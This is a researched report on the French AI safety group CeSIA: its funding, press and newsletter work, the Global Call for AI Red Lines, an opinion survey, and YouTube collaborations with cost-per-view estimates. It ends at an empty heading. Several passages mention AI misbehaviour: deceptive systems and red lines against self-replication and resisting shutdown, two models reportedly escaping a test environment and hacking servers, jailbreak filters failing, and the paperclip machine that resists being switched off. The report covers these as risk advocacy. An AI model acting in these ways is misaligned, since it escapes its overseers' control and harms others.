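# CeSIA's public communication and media work on AI risk in France

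## What is CeSIA, and why does it address the general public?

CeSIA (pronounced "seez-ya") is a non-profit organisation in Paris that has worked since 2024 to reduce the risks of artificial intelligence. The acronym stands for Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, and in English the organisation calls itself the French Center for AI Safety. Its staff teach, do technical research, advise governments and international bodies, and speak to the general public through the press, a newsletter and YouTube. In its introductory announcement in late 2024, CeSIA described its mission as "fostering a culture of AI safety" in France and Europe. The word "sécurité" in its name means safety, not security, which French speakers usually translate as "sûreté".

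AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including harm that their makers did not intend. Much of it concerns catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that AI causes harm on a very large scale, for example by helping someone engineer a pandemic or through loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop a system. AI ethics is work on AI's present effects on people, such as bias, surveillance and working conditions. The two subjects overlap, but in France they often belong to separate communities. *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l'IA*, a May 2026 issue of CeSIA's newsletter, lists deepfakes, scams and algorithmic bias among AI's current harms, and AI-assisted chemical or biological weapons and loss of control among its more prospective risks. CeSIA talks about both, but it exists because of the prospective risks.

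### From EffiSciences to CeSIA

CeSIA grew out of EffiSciences, an association of students and researchers that started in January 2022 to turn scientific research towards the century's most pressing problems. By June 2023 it had about 20 volunteers and 4 employees, and it worked on AI safety, biological risks and climate change. That month, Dana, Ségerie and Berthet reviewed the AI unit's first year in *Introducing EffiSciences' AI Safety Unit*. The unit had reached 700 students through bootcamps, university courses, hackathons and talks, and by its own count 30 of them were turning their careers towards AI safety.

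CeSIA has given two dates for its founding. In the late 2024 announcement, it wrote that it had started in March of that year. In an application on Manifund, a website where donors fund charitable projects, it gave May 2024 and named EffiSciences as its founder. CeSIA may have started work in March and launched publicly in May. Neither date seems to mark its legal independence, because Florent Berthet, one of its leaders, told a prospective donor on the same page that EffiSciences remained CeSIA's legal structure until the team could register a separate non-profit.

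Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (also spelled Ségerie), who had led the AI safety unit at EffiSciences since 2022, became executive director. Berthet, who was then executive director of EffiSciences and had earlier co-founded the effective altruism group EA France, ran operations. Alexandre Variengien headed research, Manuel Bimich headed strategy, and Vincent Corruble, an associate professor at Sorbonne University, was part-time scientific director. By December 2025 the core team had changed. CeSIA's *From Nobel Signatures to Binding Red Lines*, another funding application, lists Segerie and Berthet alongside Pauline Charazac, a former adviser at the OECD (an intergovernmental economic organisation of mostly rich countries), Charles Martinet as head of public affairs, and Arthur Grimonpont as head of editorial.

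CeSIA has stayed small. It reported 8 employees, 3 freelancers and "numerous volunteers" in late 2024, and Segerie wrote in a CV published in early 2026 that he leads a team of seven. The counts may not cover the same kinds of staff, but they give no sign of growth.

CeSIA's 2024 budget was $338,000 for twelve months, including $212,000 for salaries, and it had raised $150,000 when it applied. Its early funders included Longview Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, the German donation platform Effektiv Spenden and a new Swedish foundation not named in the announcement. The European Commission's Erasmus+ programme paid for some of the bootcamps. On 9 December 2025, Longview recommended a grant of $2 million over two years, which is roughly three times the 2024 budget per year, but CeSIA said it had not yet received any of the money.

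CeSIA's staff spend most of their time on work other than public communication. They teach an accredited AI safety course at two of the Écoles normales supérieures, among the most selective institutions in France, and wrote a textbook, the AI Safety Atlas. They created ML4Good, a ten-day bootcamp that a separate organisation now runs, and BELLS, a test of the filters that companies put around language models. They contributed to the Code of Practice under the EU AI Act. In September 2025, with two partner organisations, they launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal to governments to agree on a worldwide ban on certain uses and capabilities of AI.

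### Why the founders turned to the public

Little in the early work at EffiSciences pointed towards a mass audience. Dana and colleagues advised other organisers to "optimize for a very small number of people", because internships and doctoral places in the field were so scarce that only exceptionally able or motivated students would get them. Their own plan led from exposure to the subject, through technical training and research, to alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. They concentrated on the first two stages and meant to leave promoting concrete governance measures to other organisations. They had also found that talks did little to interest students in the field, since speakers got no quick feedback and people seemed to need one-to-one contact before they engaged. In 2023, that was some reason to doubt that a newspaper article or a video would do better.

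But the same text contains the first plans for media work. French outlets had begun to publish regularly on AI, and the EffiSciences team thought they were well placed to comment, as the only people who had taught university courses on its risks in France. They had already appeared in several French media outlets, but never to talk about AI risk specifically. The next year, in 2024, CeSIA told donors that public advocacy "was not a priority for us previously" but would now be one of its core activities. It already had an op-ed in a major newspaper, supported by Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent machine learning researchers.

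The main change was in the founders' view of what limits safety work. In the announcement, CeSIA argued that technical research was not enough, because policymakers' and the public's limited understanding would hold back any solution it produced. It described many developers and policymakers, and most of the population, as "completely oblivious" to the catastrophic risks. The founders also wanted to do work that nobody else was likely to do, and explaining these risks to a French audience met that criterion better than starting another technical team.

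CeSIA has a theory of change for its public outreach, an account of how this work should lead to the result it wants. According to this theory, when staff inform the general public, and scientists in particular, about the risks of AI, some of them start to take part in the debate. Policymakers pick up the stories that circulate in society and hear the worries of their families, colleagues and communities. This influences what their institutions treat as a priority, and so what those institutions decide. CeSIA hopes the resulting decisions will mean better practice in companies and effective regulation.

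This is plausible, but CeSIA cited no evidence for it in the announcement, and some of the links are hard to check. Audience figures help with the first, but nobody records what a minister's adviser hears in private conversations. Segerie himself pointed out a gap in the middle of the chain in a July 2026 essay, *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. People say they are worried when a pollster asks about AI, but they hardly mention it otherwise. In the American polls he cites, the share of YouGov respondents who said AI would affect society negatively rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, but only about 1% of people named AI when Gallup asked for the country's most important problem. If officials respond to what voters bring up unprompted, a public that expresses worry only when asked about AI will not influence them much.

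The theory also affected CeSIA's technical work, which was partly meant to provide material for its public communication. CeSIA wrote that research could help by "creating new narratives" for its presentations of AI risk. In BELLS, the clearest case, every filter tested failed to detect jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's restrictions) on at least one set of examples, with detection rates there below 34.2%. The team concluded, in terms a lay audience can follow, that safeguards are not ready and are full of holes. When they present the risks, they prefer demonstrated failures and avoid theoretical arguments such as the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a system of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal.

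France was an important place to work on AI risk, and a small group in Paris could hope for more influence there than its size would normally allow. Meta, Google DeepMind, Hugging Face, Mistral AI and OpenAI all had research centres or offices in the country. The French government had expressed strong reservations about the AI Act while the EU was negotiating it. It also favoured open-source AI, which CeSIA considered a risk because developers lose much of their control over a model once anyone can download it. And France was about to host the AI Action Summit of February 2025, the successor to international meetings in Britain and South Korea.

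In spring 2025, CeSIA made a more pointed argument for outreach in *Scaling AI safety awareness via content creators*, an application to fund one full-time post for three to six months. The team wrote that the political bottleneck was spreading knowledge about AI risks, since the knowledge itself was "already plentiful". Good explanations existed, they argued, but mostly reached people who were already convinced, and a research organisation would need a great deal of time to build a large audience of its own. CeSIA therefore worked with YouTubers who already had large audiences. Because the application sought money for dissemination, CeSIA had a strong incentive to identify dissemination as the bottleneck.

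In his 2026 essay, Segerie makes a related case but argues that the people who matter most are now the 100 to 1,000 whose beliefs decide how seriously governments take the problem. He wants advocates to meet them, and journalists, repeatedly. He cites a study by Broockman and Kalla in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, a very small effect. He concludes that a single meeting with an official achieves almost nothing, and that an issue becomes a priority only after officials have heard about it many times, through several channels and from independent people. On that view, the press and YouTube are useful largely because they give officials other ways to encounter the same concern. This role is more modest than the one CeSIA gave the public in 2024, and probably easier to defend.

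Segerie tells readers to discount his view because he runs an organisation that does this kind of work. Richard Ngo, a writer on AI safety, has argued that awareness-raising backfires when advocates have no concrete proposals, because the alarm then feeds a race to build the technology. Segerie partly agrees, but thinks the field now has proposals ready. He finds it harder to answer the worry that an organisation known for advocacy will be shut out of technical and diplomatic discussions, and admits that CeSIA is included in them partly because the people there see it as a serious organisation. This worry affected CeSIA's website redesign, when someone persuaded him to take down the page on risks, even though CeSIA exists to tell people about them. He now considers this a mistake, as he writes in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*.

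### Half a post and a few volunteers

CeSIA had few resources at first. Commenting on its 2024 application, Neel Nanda, a well-known researcher who studies the inner workings of AI models, asked why such a small and new organisation was attempting advocacy, technical research and teaching all at once, and how concerned its leaders were about being spread too thin. Berthet agreed that this was a good point and said they might eventually have to narrow their work. For now, he wanted to try several approaches, see which had the most effect and drop the others if necessary. He also thought the activities supported each other, because teaching brought in volunteers, of whom there were more than 15, and the technical work helped CeSIA gain access to public institutions.

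His reply shows how little of this was public communication. Berthet wrote on CeSIA's page that the public awareness team consisted of one employee working about half time and three or four volunteers. They had begun to work with journalists, publish a newsletter and post on social media, and he expected to know more within weeks about how well each of these worked. That was optimistic, because the later links in the theory of change are hard to measure.

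CeSIA narrowed its work somewhat, but not clearly in favour of outreach. ML4Good moved to its own organisation. By early 2026, Segerie described three tracks of work, for France, Europe and international agreements, and listed media work among the achievements. The newsletter's introduction also changed. CeSIA's *À qui profite la simplification des règles ?* still described the organisation as a non-profit for training, research and spreading information about AI. The March issue, CeSIA's *L'enfer est pavé de bonnes inventions* (2026), described it as a centre of expertise and independent think tank for the prevention of major risks, and no longer mentioned spreading information.

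Two months later, though, CeSIA advertised for a head of communications. CeSIA's *The AI industry is where banking was in 2006. We're hiring* sought someone fluent in French and English to run strategy, press relations and crisis communications. The job was open at two levels of seniority, with a deadline of 22 May 2026. According to the listing on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*, the post was full-time, paid €50,000 to €65,000 a year and was aimed at French and European media. CeSIA's main goal for the following 18 months was to replace AI companies' voluntary commitments with binding ones, and it described the gap between what French citizens wanted and what their institutions were doing as "large, and underexploited". That summer, Segerie guessed that perhaps five people in all of France were meeting policymakers and journalists about these risks.

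## What has CeSIA argued in the French press, on air and in its newsletter?

CeSIA's first argument in the French press was for red lines, or worldwide bans on certain uses and capabilities of AI. It made this argument in a 2024 op-ed, "It is urgent to define red lines that must not be crossed". The same demand is central to the campaign it launched at the United Nations in 2025 and reappears in the opinion survey it commissioned in 2026.

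### The 2024 op-ed

In its late 2024 announcement, CeSIA gave the op-ed's title and Yoshua Bengio's name, but no newspaper, date or other signatory. Most of the activities it listed there were from the previous six months, so the op-ed probably dates from the middle or second half of 2024. CeSIA describes the op-ed once as published "with" Bengio and once as "supported by" him, so he may have co-written it or only endorsed it.

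A red line rules something out whatever its benefits, whereas in most AI regulation governments weigh benefits against risks and ask companies to reduce the risks. Red lines suit newspaper articles because readers do not have to accept any forecast about superintelligence to agree that no AI system should control nuclear weapons. It is harder to decide exactly where each line should be. At a Paris symposium that CeSIA co-organised in 2024, with talks by Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, the panellists were all interested in red lines, but that is far from agreeing on one.

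CeSIA's other signed articles from this period were written for specialists rather than newspaper readers. It wrote a post for the OECD's AI Policy Observatory on the need for global coordination and on the government institutes that test AI models. Segerie lists a later article on the same site, written with Russell, about global red lines.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

On 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly in New York, CeSIA launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines with The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced it that morning at the high-level meeting for the UN's 80th anniversary. The organisers' press release, Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement*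 (2025), reported more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations among the signatories, including 10 Nobel laureates and 9 former heads of state or ministers. Employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed.

The signatories ask governments to reach an international political agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, and to make it operational, with robust enforcement. In the French version of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA*, they write that AI could soon far exceed human abilities, that some advanced systems have already behaved in deceptive and harmful ways, and that companies are nevertheless giving these systems more autonomy. Many experts expect human control to become harder to keep in the coming years, so governments should act while they still can. The harms they list include engineered pandemics, threats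 to international security, mass unemployment, disinformation and the manipulation of children. The list is broad enough that people who disagree about which risk matters most can sign the same text.

The organisers do not endorse any particular red line and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats, but they do give two groups of examples. The first group covers uses of AI, such as giving it the decision to launch nuclear weapons, carrying out mass surveillance, or deceiving users into thinking they are talking to a human. The second covers what the systems themselves can do, such as copying or significantly improving themselves without human authorisation, helping someone develop weapons of mass destruction, or continuing to run when people have lost control and need to shut them down.

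The organisers cite earlier treaties to show that such bans are possible. States negotiated agreements on nuclear proliferation and biological weapons during the Cold War, and under the Chemical Weapons Convention they have destroyed all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. These precedents are good evidence that rivals can agree on a ban, but weaker evidence that anyone could check compliance. Inspectors can weigh a chemical stockpile, but they cannot easily find every copy of a computer program. The organisers propose an international technical body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, but have not settled what it would have to inspect.

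The signatories want an agreement with working enforcement by the end of 2026, but the organisers' plan would only start a treaty process by then. In the appeal's Q&A, the organisers suggest that the UN General Assembly could begin work on a resolution inviting negotiations, or a group of willing states could issue a statement launching them. The organisers had also hoped that states would endorse some first red lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026, but in their later account of the summit they mention only a workshop of their own.

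By mid-2026, the campaign counted more than 300 prominent figures and 90 organisations. It also listed 11 former heads of state and ministers and 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, the main prize in computer science. Because the figure of 15 covers two prizes, it is not comparable with the 10 Nobel laureates at launch. In his CV, Segerie gives 12 Nobel laureates and "10 former heads of state", without mentioning that the campaign's category includes ministers. Signatories well known in France include the climate scientist Jean Jouzel, the former environment minister Brice Lalonde, the AI professor Laurence Devillers and Thibaut Bruttin, who heads Reporters Without Borders.

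Segerie counts more than 300 media mentions of the Call but does not explain how he counted them. Two of the seven outlets he names, *Le Monde* and the news agency AFP, are French. AFP and the Associated Press, which he also names, sell their stories to hundreds of other outlets, so a few agency reports could account for a large share of the total. The figure shows that the launch was international news, but it reveals little about how much of the coverage French readers saw or whether they learned that a Paris organisation was behind the Call.

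The next day, for example, *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late* (Jackson, 2025) appeared in eWeek, an American trade publication. It opened with the number and standing of the signatories, then gave bans on AI launching nuclear weapons and on mass surveillance as examples of the rules they wanted. The organisers offer both only as illustrations, but a reader of the article could easily take them for demands and think the Call is more specific than it is.

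### Interviews

CeSIA's other press and radio work is harder to reconstruct. In the same CV, Segerie writes that CeSIA has appeared on France Inter, the main public radio station, and that *Le Monde* and the business daily *Les Échos* have "featured or cited" it, but he gives no dates or subjects. The France Inter appearance was presumably an interview. "Featured or cited" could describe anything from a long profile to one sentence in an article about something else, and the *Le Monde* entry may simply refer to the paper's coverage of the Call. These entries are evidence that French journalists know of CeSIA and sometimes turn to it, but not of what it told their audiences.

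### The newsletter

CeSIA's arguments are much easier to follow in its newsletter, which it publishes on Substack in French with an English version below. Issues open with an essay of several hundred words, followed by a news digest with regular headings for new capabilities, evidence of harm, geopolitics and law. The harms heading is "Pièces à conviction", the French term for exhibits in a criminal trial. The digest also reports benefits of AI, and one issue in May 2026 included a model that finds pancreatic cancer up to three years before diagnosis. Most digest items are one-sentence summaries of other outlets' reporting, so CeSIA's own views are mainly in the essays.

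CeSIA began its March 2026 essay on autonomous weapons with a warning from a spokesman for the Chinese defence ministry that unlimited military use of AI could lead to loss of control, which he compared to the film *Terminator*. CeSIA then pointed out that superintelligence does not exist yet, but that soldiers increasingly just approve targets a machine has already found and tracked. About 130 countries have expressed some support for an agreement on such weapons, but Russia, the United States and Israel have not. In February 2025, France put forward a non-binding declaration that no machine should make a life-or-death decision, which 27 states signed. The EU's AI Act does not cover military uses. The essay's focus on what armies are already doing fits the team's preference for demonstrated failures over theory.

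In May, CeSIA's *Téléphone rouge* argued that the United States and China need an equivalent for AI of the hotline that Washington and Moscow opened in 1963. It responded to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had reportedly found thousands of unknown security flaws in common software. Anthropic had given access only to about twenty companies. CeSIA had welcomed this but warned that competitors would soon release models with similar abilities, and by its account OpenAI did so barely two weeks later with GPT-5.5. CeSIA objects that a few companies expose everyone to the threat of hacking and then make everyone dependent on them for protection. It concludes that cooperation between the two countries would be in each one's self-interest. It sees speed as the main obstacle, because diplomats are used to arsenals that take a decade to build, while AI changes within months.

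The late July issue, *Attachez vos ceintures* ("Fasten your seatbelts"), compares AI with aviation. Under the 1,389-page European standard for large aircraft, any failure that could bring down a plane must have a probability below one in a billion per flight hour. The regulator checks this itself, and its pilots take part in the test flights. Under the AI Act, companies assess their own models against thresholds of acceptable risk that they set themselves. CeSIA points out that even a pressure cooker needs third-party certification before it can be sold in Europe.

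The comparison is fair about who does the checking. CeSIA goes further and says AI incidents happen daily because independent evaluation is lacking, but it offers no evidence that outside evaluation would have prevented them. In its main example, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked the servers of the company Hugging Face. This happened during OpenAI's internal testing, so a certificate required before sale might not have prevented it. CeSIA also responds to people who blame regulation for Europe's lag in AI. It writes that the AI Act did not exist when ChatGPT came out, and that the Act applies to American and Chinese providers as well. This addresses how the lag began, but not whether the rules have discouraged European companies since.

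The essay leads up to an open letter that CeSIA had sent to the President of the European Commission on 9 July 2026. Six other European organisations signed it, as did Bengio, Russell and Brando Benifei, one of the two members who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act. The signatories asked the Commission to enforce the Act diligently. From 2 August, the Commission would for the first time be able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, have the models evaluated, order corrections and, as a last resort, impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue.

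The letter makes a more modest request than the Global Call. CeSIA considers the obligations in the Act minimal, but they are already law, and the Commission could act on them without a new treaty. The signatories changed less than the request did. Bengio had backed the 2024 op-ed, and he, Russell and Benifei had all signed the Call. Segerie has argued that officials take an issue seriously after hearing about it from many independent people, but a Commission official who saw both the letter and the Call would have seen some of the same names.

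### The OpinionWay survey

In May 2026, CeSIA published the results of a survey it had commissioned from the French polling company OpinionWay. France held the G7 presidency at the time, and the group's digital ministers were due to meet in Paris on 29 May. CeSIA reported that 8% of French people wanted to accelerate AI development in France and Europe, while 42% wanted to slow it down sharply or pause it temporarily. It contrasted these figures with Emmanuel Macron's promise at the AI Action Summit that France and Europe would accelerate.

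Sixty-two percent thought AI should be "primarily oriented towards safety, rights and ethics", while 21% preferred "performance and innovation". Asked about particular risks, 78% said they were worried that AI could help people design chemical or biological weapons, and 75% feared losing control of some AI systems. Nearly eight in ten supported international agreements to ban uses and capabilities of AI that threaten human life or fundamental rights. Large majorities also backed mandatory independent audits, stronger legal liability for AI providers and an obligation to report incidents.

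CeSIA's article gives no sample size, fieldwork dates or full question wording. Sampling error is probably the smaller problem. If OpinionWay surveyed about 1,000 people, as French polling companies often do, the margin of error would be about three points on the 42% and less than two on the 8%. Far more people would still want a sharp slowdown or a pause than an acceleration.

The other half of the sample's views on pace matter more. The two published figures add up to 50%, and CeSIA does not break down the rest. These people may want development to continue at its present speed, want a slight slowdown, or have no opinion. If most of them chose a slight slowdown, a clear majority favours slowing AI, but if most are content with the current pace, the French are divided. CeSIA nevertheless wrote that accelerated development unites everyone against it. The published figures do not support that,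 because people who do not want AI to speed up may still accept its present course.

CeSIA also stressed that these views cross party lines, but published no figures by party. Results for different political and social groups would show whether agreement on AI is as broad as CeSIA believes. The polling company Cluster17 divides the French population into such groups, and used them in *Le regard des Français sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a poll of 1,543 people for the magazine *Le Point* in the week before the AI Action Summit. One group is young, highly educated and in favour of breaking with the market economy, while another is strongly attached to the institutions of the Republic.

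### How the results compare with other polls

Pollsters were asking the French about AI before CeSIA existed. In April 2023, Cluster17 questioned 2,242 adults online for *Regard des Français sur le développement de l'intelligence artificielle* (2023), another poll for *Le Point*. Less than three weeks earlier, about a thousand public figures, including Elon Musk, had called for a pause in advanced AI research in an open letter, according to a June report by Viavoice (2023) for the association Impact AI. The idea of a pause, which OpinionWay asked about in 2026, was therefore public about a year before CeSIA began work.

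Viavoice interpreted the public mood very differently from CeSIA. It treated warnings of catastrophe, revived by that letter and a petition in May, as one story about AI among several. It wrote that most French people thought of AI in terms of the tools already spreading at home and at work. Both interpretations could be right if people worry about loss of control when a pollster raises it and think about everyday uses the rest of the time.

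The wording of the question strongly affects these poll results. Ipsos' *L'usage de l'intelligence artificielle par les Français* (2025), a survey for the engineering school CESI, asked people for the main risks of using generative AI, and the spread of fake news came first. That question leads people to think of tools like ChatGPT and makes them choose between risks. According to CeSIA, OpinionWay asked how worried people were about specific dangers, and a person can be worried about all of them. High figures for biological weapons and loss of control are therefore compatible with fake news being the risk people think of first.

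The question on priorities has a different weakness. "Safety, rights and ethics" combines three concerns, so someone who cares only about surveillance or discrimination would choose it as readily as someone who fears a catastrophe. The 62% is a fair measure of support for putting protection first, but not of how many people share CeSIA's particular concerns. The question on international agreements is even easier to agree with, because it describes the things to be banned as threats to human life or fundamental rights, which few people would defend. A question that named a specific ban and a drawback, such as giving up a useful model, would be a harder test of support for red lines.

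A poll with the opposite kind of sponsor also found reservations about AI, although it presented them within a more favourable account of technology. In May 2025, *Les enjeux du numérique et du développement de l'Intelligence Artificielle* (Gérard, Reich and Riedler, 2025) reported on a Toluna Harris Interactive survey for Google and the consultancy Euralia. The French thought that digital technology in general was good for companies and society. They were more divided on AI, and people who did not use it were especially critical. Two lawyers analysed the results in *Ce que la perception des Français dit de notre rapport collectif* (Bencheliha and Mace, 2025) and described AI as a technology that people find fascinating and promising but also worrying.

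Sponsorship can explain which questions a pollster asks and which result becomes the headline. CeSIA chose to lead with the 8% who want to accelerate AI development rather than the 42% who want a sharp slowdown or a pause. Sponsorship does not explain the reservations in Google's own survey, since a company that sells AI has little to gain from them. The 42% figure has the least outside support, because none of the other results measures how many people want development to slow or stop.

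Views also differ on what politicians should conclude from such doubts. CeSIA told its readers that France had a "democratic mandate" to press for stricter rules at the G7. *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets*, a Social Europe article on a 2026 survey in several European countries, also finds a mandate in public opinion, but calls it constructive and denies that there is a backlash. Women were more negative about AI than men in every country surveyed, and the article suggests that deepfakes and harassment partly explain this. If that is right, some of the public support CeSIA cites comes from people whose main concern is harm that AI is already doing.

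## How did CeSIA work with French YouTubers and podcasters, and how many people did it reach?

CeSIA reached its largest audience through a video that the French YouTuber Ego published in 2024. CeSIA's staff gave about 20 hours of free advice before the video came out, but CeSIA did not make or pay for it. The video had more than 4 million views within a few months.

### How the advice worked

CeSIA described its method in the 2025 proposal for a full-time post. Staff look for a creator with a large, engaged audience, preferably someone who already explains science, and encourage them to cover the risks of AI. They offer free scientific advice, which includes checking facts, strengthening arguments and suggesting angles, and they can put the creator in touch with specialists. The creator makes the video and decides on its tone and final cut. CeSIA wanted creators to keep their usual style,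 because viewers may accept a message from a YouTuber they trust that they would ignore from an institution.

Creators have their own reasons to accept free fact-checking, which helps them reassure viewers that their content is accurate. *La médiatisation des vulgarisateurs scientifiques sur YouTube* (Blanchard, 2025), a study of how the French press portrays amateur science YouTubers, notes that they have to provide this reassurance while also entertaining their viewers.

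A creator's audience can be much larger than an organisation's own, as it was for ControlAI, a British non-profit that also campaigns on AI risk. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that all the videos on ControlAI's own channel received just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration with a YouTuber received 1.6 million. An episode of the American science show SciShow that ControlAI sponsored received 1.8 million. Unlike ControlAI, CeSIA did not pay for its collaborations and contributed only its staff's time.

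### Nine YouTubers, two of them named

In late 2024, CeSIA counted nine French YouTubers whom it had advised, worked with or given interviews to. It did not name them, and the 2025 proposal names only Ego and IA Mania. Because the count includes interviews, some of the nine may only have interviewed someone from CeSIA.

IA Mania was the first YouTuber CeSIA advised. Staff spent about 10 hours on the video, which received 25,000 views, and CeSIA says it was not aiming very high at that point. His earlier videos had been more in favour of developing AI quickly. CeSIA found this collaboration harder than the one with Ego, but was "quite satisfied" with the result.

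A third creator may be Shaïman Thürler, host of the podcast *Le Futurologue*, whom CeSIA lists among its collaborators. My Podcast Data's episode list for *Le Futurologue* describes one guest as an AI safety researcher on the board of EffiSciences who had co-founded a European network for AI safety. The description fits Jonathan Claybrough, a member of CeSIA's board. The conversation seems to have covered the existential risk of automation, possible solutions and whether companies should release AI models openly. The episode may predate CeSIA, since the description mentions only EffiSciences.

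Thürler also interviewed people with other priorities. Lê Nguyên Hoang, whose YouTube channel Science4All has 240,000 subscribers, explained why he focuses on recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see online. In a question-and-answer episode, Thürler responded to the complaint that his channel spent too much time on AI's dangers and too little on its potential.

Segerie mentions "numerous podcasts and YouTube programmes" in his 2026 CV, without naming any. CeSIA's podcast work probably extended beyond this one example, but nobody has published audience figures for it.

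### The paperclip factory

Ego's video is called "L'horreur existentielle de l'usine à trombones" ("The existential horror of the paperclip factory"). Human Coders' *Un trombone. Deux trombones. Trois trombones..?* reproduces the video's description, which cites a paper from August 2024. The video had been online for at least a month when CeSIA announced its figures late that year, so Ego must have published it between August and about November.

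The paperclip factory comes from a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Someone tells a very capable machine to make as many paperclips as possible. This goal sounds harmless but is dangerous because it has no limit. The machine can make more paperclips if it controls more material and energy, and none if someone switches it off. It therefore takes whatever resources it can and resists any attempt to stop it, even though it is not hostile to people.

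Ego's sources suggest how the video connects this story to real systems. They include a spreadsheet of "bad instructions", presumably cases where a program followed its instructions to the letter and defeated their purpose. "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power", a mathematical paper, argues that gaining power and keeping options open help with a wide range of goals. Other papers cover deception by AI systems, an AI that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy, and the weaknesses of training models on human feedback. Segerie co-wrote the last of these.

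CeSIA's most successful collaboration, with Ego, started from the paperclip story, a standard illustration of the orthogonality thesis. CeSIA's staff leave this kind of theory out of their own presentations, though Ego's sources also include observed failures. Ego may have known better than CeSIA what a general audience would watch.

CeSIA says it adjusted the video to keep its message from being too "doomy" or paralysing. It has not said which passages changed, so outsiders cannot judge how much difference this made. The video's description gives viewers something to do by inviting them to CeSIA's website and its server on the chat platform Discord.

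Viewers who commented on CeSIA's funding page were enthusiastic. Clément Dumas wrote that the video had made AI safety "much more mainstream in France". Many of his relatives had asked him about it, and when he gave a talk on AI safety at his university, many students had seen the video and already knew the basics of alignment. This suggests that the video reached people outside the field and that some remembered it. But his experience may not be typical, since he already gave talks on the subject and people who comment on a funding page usually support the project.

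Another commenter, Carolina Oliveira, noted that the video had more than 300,000 likes, or 7.6% of its views. She put the average for MrBeast, one of the most popular YouTubers, at about 3.4%. Her figures imply about 3.9 million views, which fits CeSIA's count. The high share of likes shows that people enjoyed the video, though possibly as a horror story.

### How many people watched?

When the video had 3 million views, CeSIA wrote in its late 2024 announcement that it had reached almost 10% of the country's YouTube users, on the basis that half of French people watch YouTube. France has about 68 million inhabitants, so 3 million is just under 9% of that half.

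The division is correct, but it counts each view as a different person in France. Some people watch a video twice or return to finish it, and a French-language video also has viewers in Belgium, Switzerland, Canada and much of Africa. If 80% of the views came from France and each viewer accounted for 1.2 views on average, three million views would mean 2 million people in France, or about 6% of CeSIA's figure of 34 million YouTube users. If YouTube has 50 million users in France, which is plausible, the share falls to 4%. These assumptions are illustrative, and Ego's channel statistics would give a better answer.

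On the same assumptions, the later figure of 4 million views would mean about 2.7 million people in France. That is a large audience for a subject CeSIA had been presenting in lecture halls.

Many of those people will not have watched to the end. *How cost effective are AI safety YouTubers*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, assumes from conversations with creators that the average view covers 33% of a video. If this holds for Ego's video, 4 million views equal the watch time of about 1.3 million full viewings. If the hopeful message CeSIA helped to include came at the end, the people who left early would have missed it.

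CeSIA also suggested that Ego's video might have reached a larger share of its public than any AI safety video in another language, but it gave no figures for other languages. In absolute numbers, the video did better than either of the two English videos that ControlAI paid for, even though English has far more speakers.

### What would a view cost?

In its 2025 proposal, CeSIA asked for $18,000 to employ someone for three months or, preferably, $36,000 for six. It estimated that six months of work had a 50% chance of bringing more than 2 million views within a year of the videos' release, a 25% chance of more than 4 million, a 10% chance of more than 10 million and a 1% chance of more than 50 million. From these estimates it calculated an expected total of 3 to 4 million views, at about 1 cent per view.

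The expected total is consistent with these probabilities. The average is 2.5 million views even if every outcome falls at the bottom of its range and the worse half of outcomes brings no views. But the best 10% of outcomes account for 1.4 million of those views, so the 1-cent figure depends heavily on the chance of another enormous success. In the median case, with 2 million views, each view costs 1.8 cents.

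CeSIA compared its figure with the sponsorship of Kurzgesagt, a German channel that makes animated science videos. It estimated that the American funder Open Philanthropy gave Kurzgesagt about $2 million a year for around ten relevant videos with 5 million views each, or 4 cents per view. CeSIA concluded that its own project would cost a quarter as much per view, though it acknowledged not knowing the details of the sponsorship. At the median, the project would cost slightly less than half as much.

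Forecasts based on CeSIA's early work with creators vary widely depending on whether they include Ego's video. The first 100 hours of this work produced just over 4 million reported views, and the same pace over the 900 hours of a six-month post would bring 36 million. The 80 hours not spent on Ego's video produced only IA Mania's 25,000 reported views, and that pace would bring about 280,000 in six months.

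| Views from a $36,000 post | Cost per view | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 280,000 | 13 cents | Early pace without Ego's video |
| 900,000 | 4 cents | Same cost as the Kurzgesagt estimate |
| 2 million | 1.8 cents | CeSIA's median forecast |
| 3 to 4 million | 1.2 to 0.9 cents | CeSIA's expected total |

The first row is probably too pessimistic, because CeSIA may have received other views that it did not report. Its median forecast falls reasonably between the two extremes. CeSIA noted that popular science communicators usually get between 100,000 and 500,000 views per video, so the new employee would have needed between 4 and 20 such videos in six months to reach 2 million. Four looks feasible, but 20 would mean a new video about every nine days.

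Sponsorship helps pay for the production of Kurzgesagt's videos, while CeSIA's budget covers only advice and the creators pay for production. At the proposal's rate of $40 an hour, the advice on Ego's video was worth $800, or 0.02 cents per view, and the advice to IA Mania was worth $400, or 1.6 cents per view. Almost all of the difference in cost per view comes from audience size, which CeSIA's advice probably did little to determine.

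*How cost effective are AI safety YouTubers* proposes a better measure, minutes watched per dollar, adjusted for quality. A long video that people finish would score higher than a short one they abandon. To use this measure, CeSIA would need figures from the creators, and someone would still have to judge the quality.

### Would Ego have made the video anyway?

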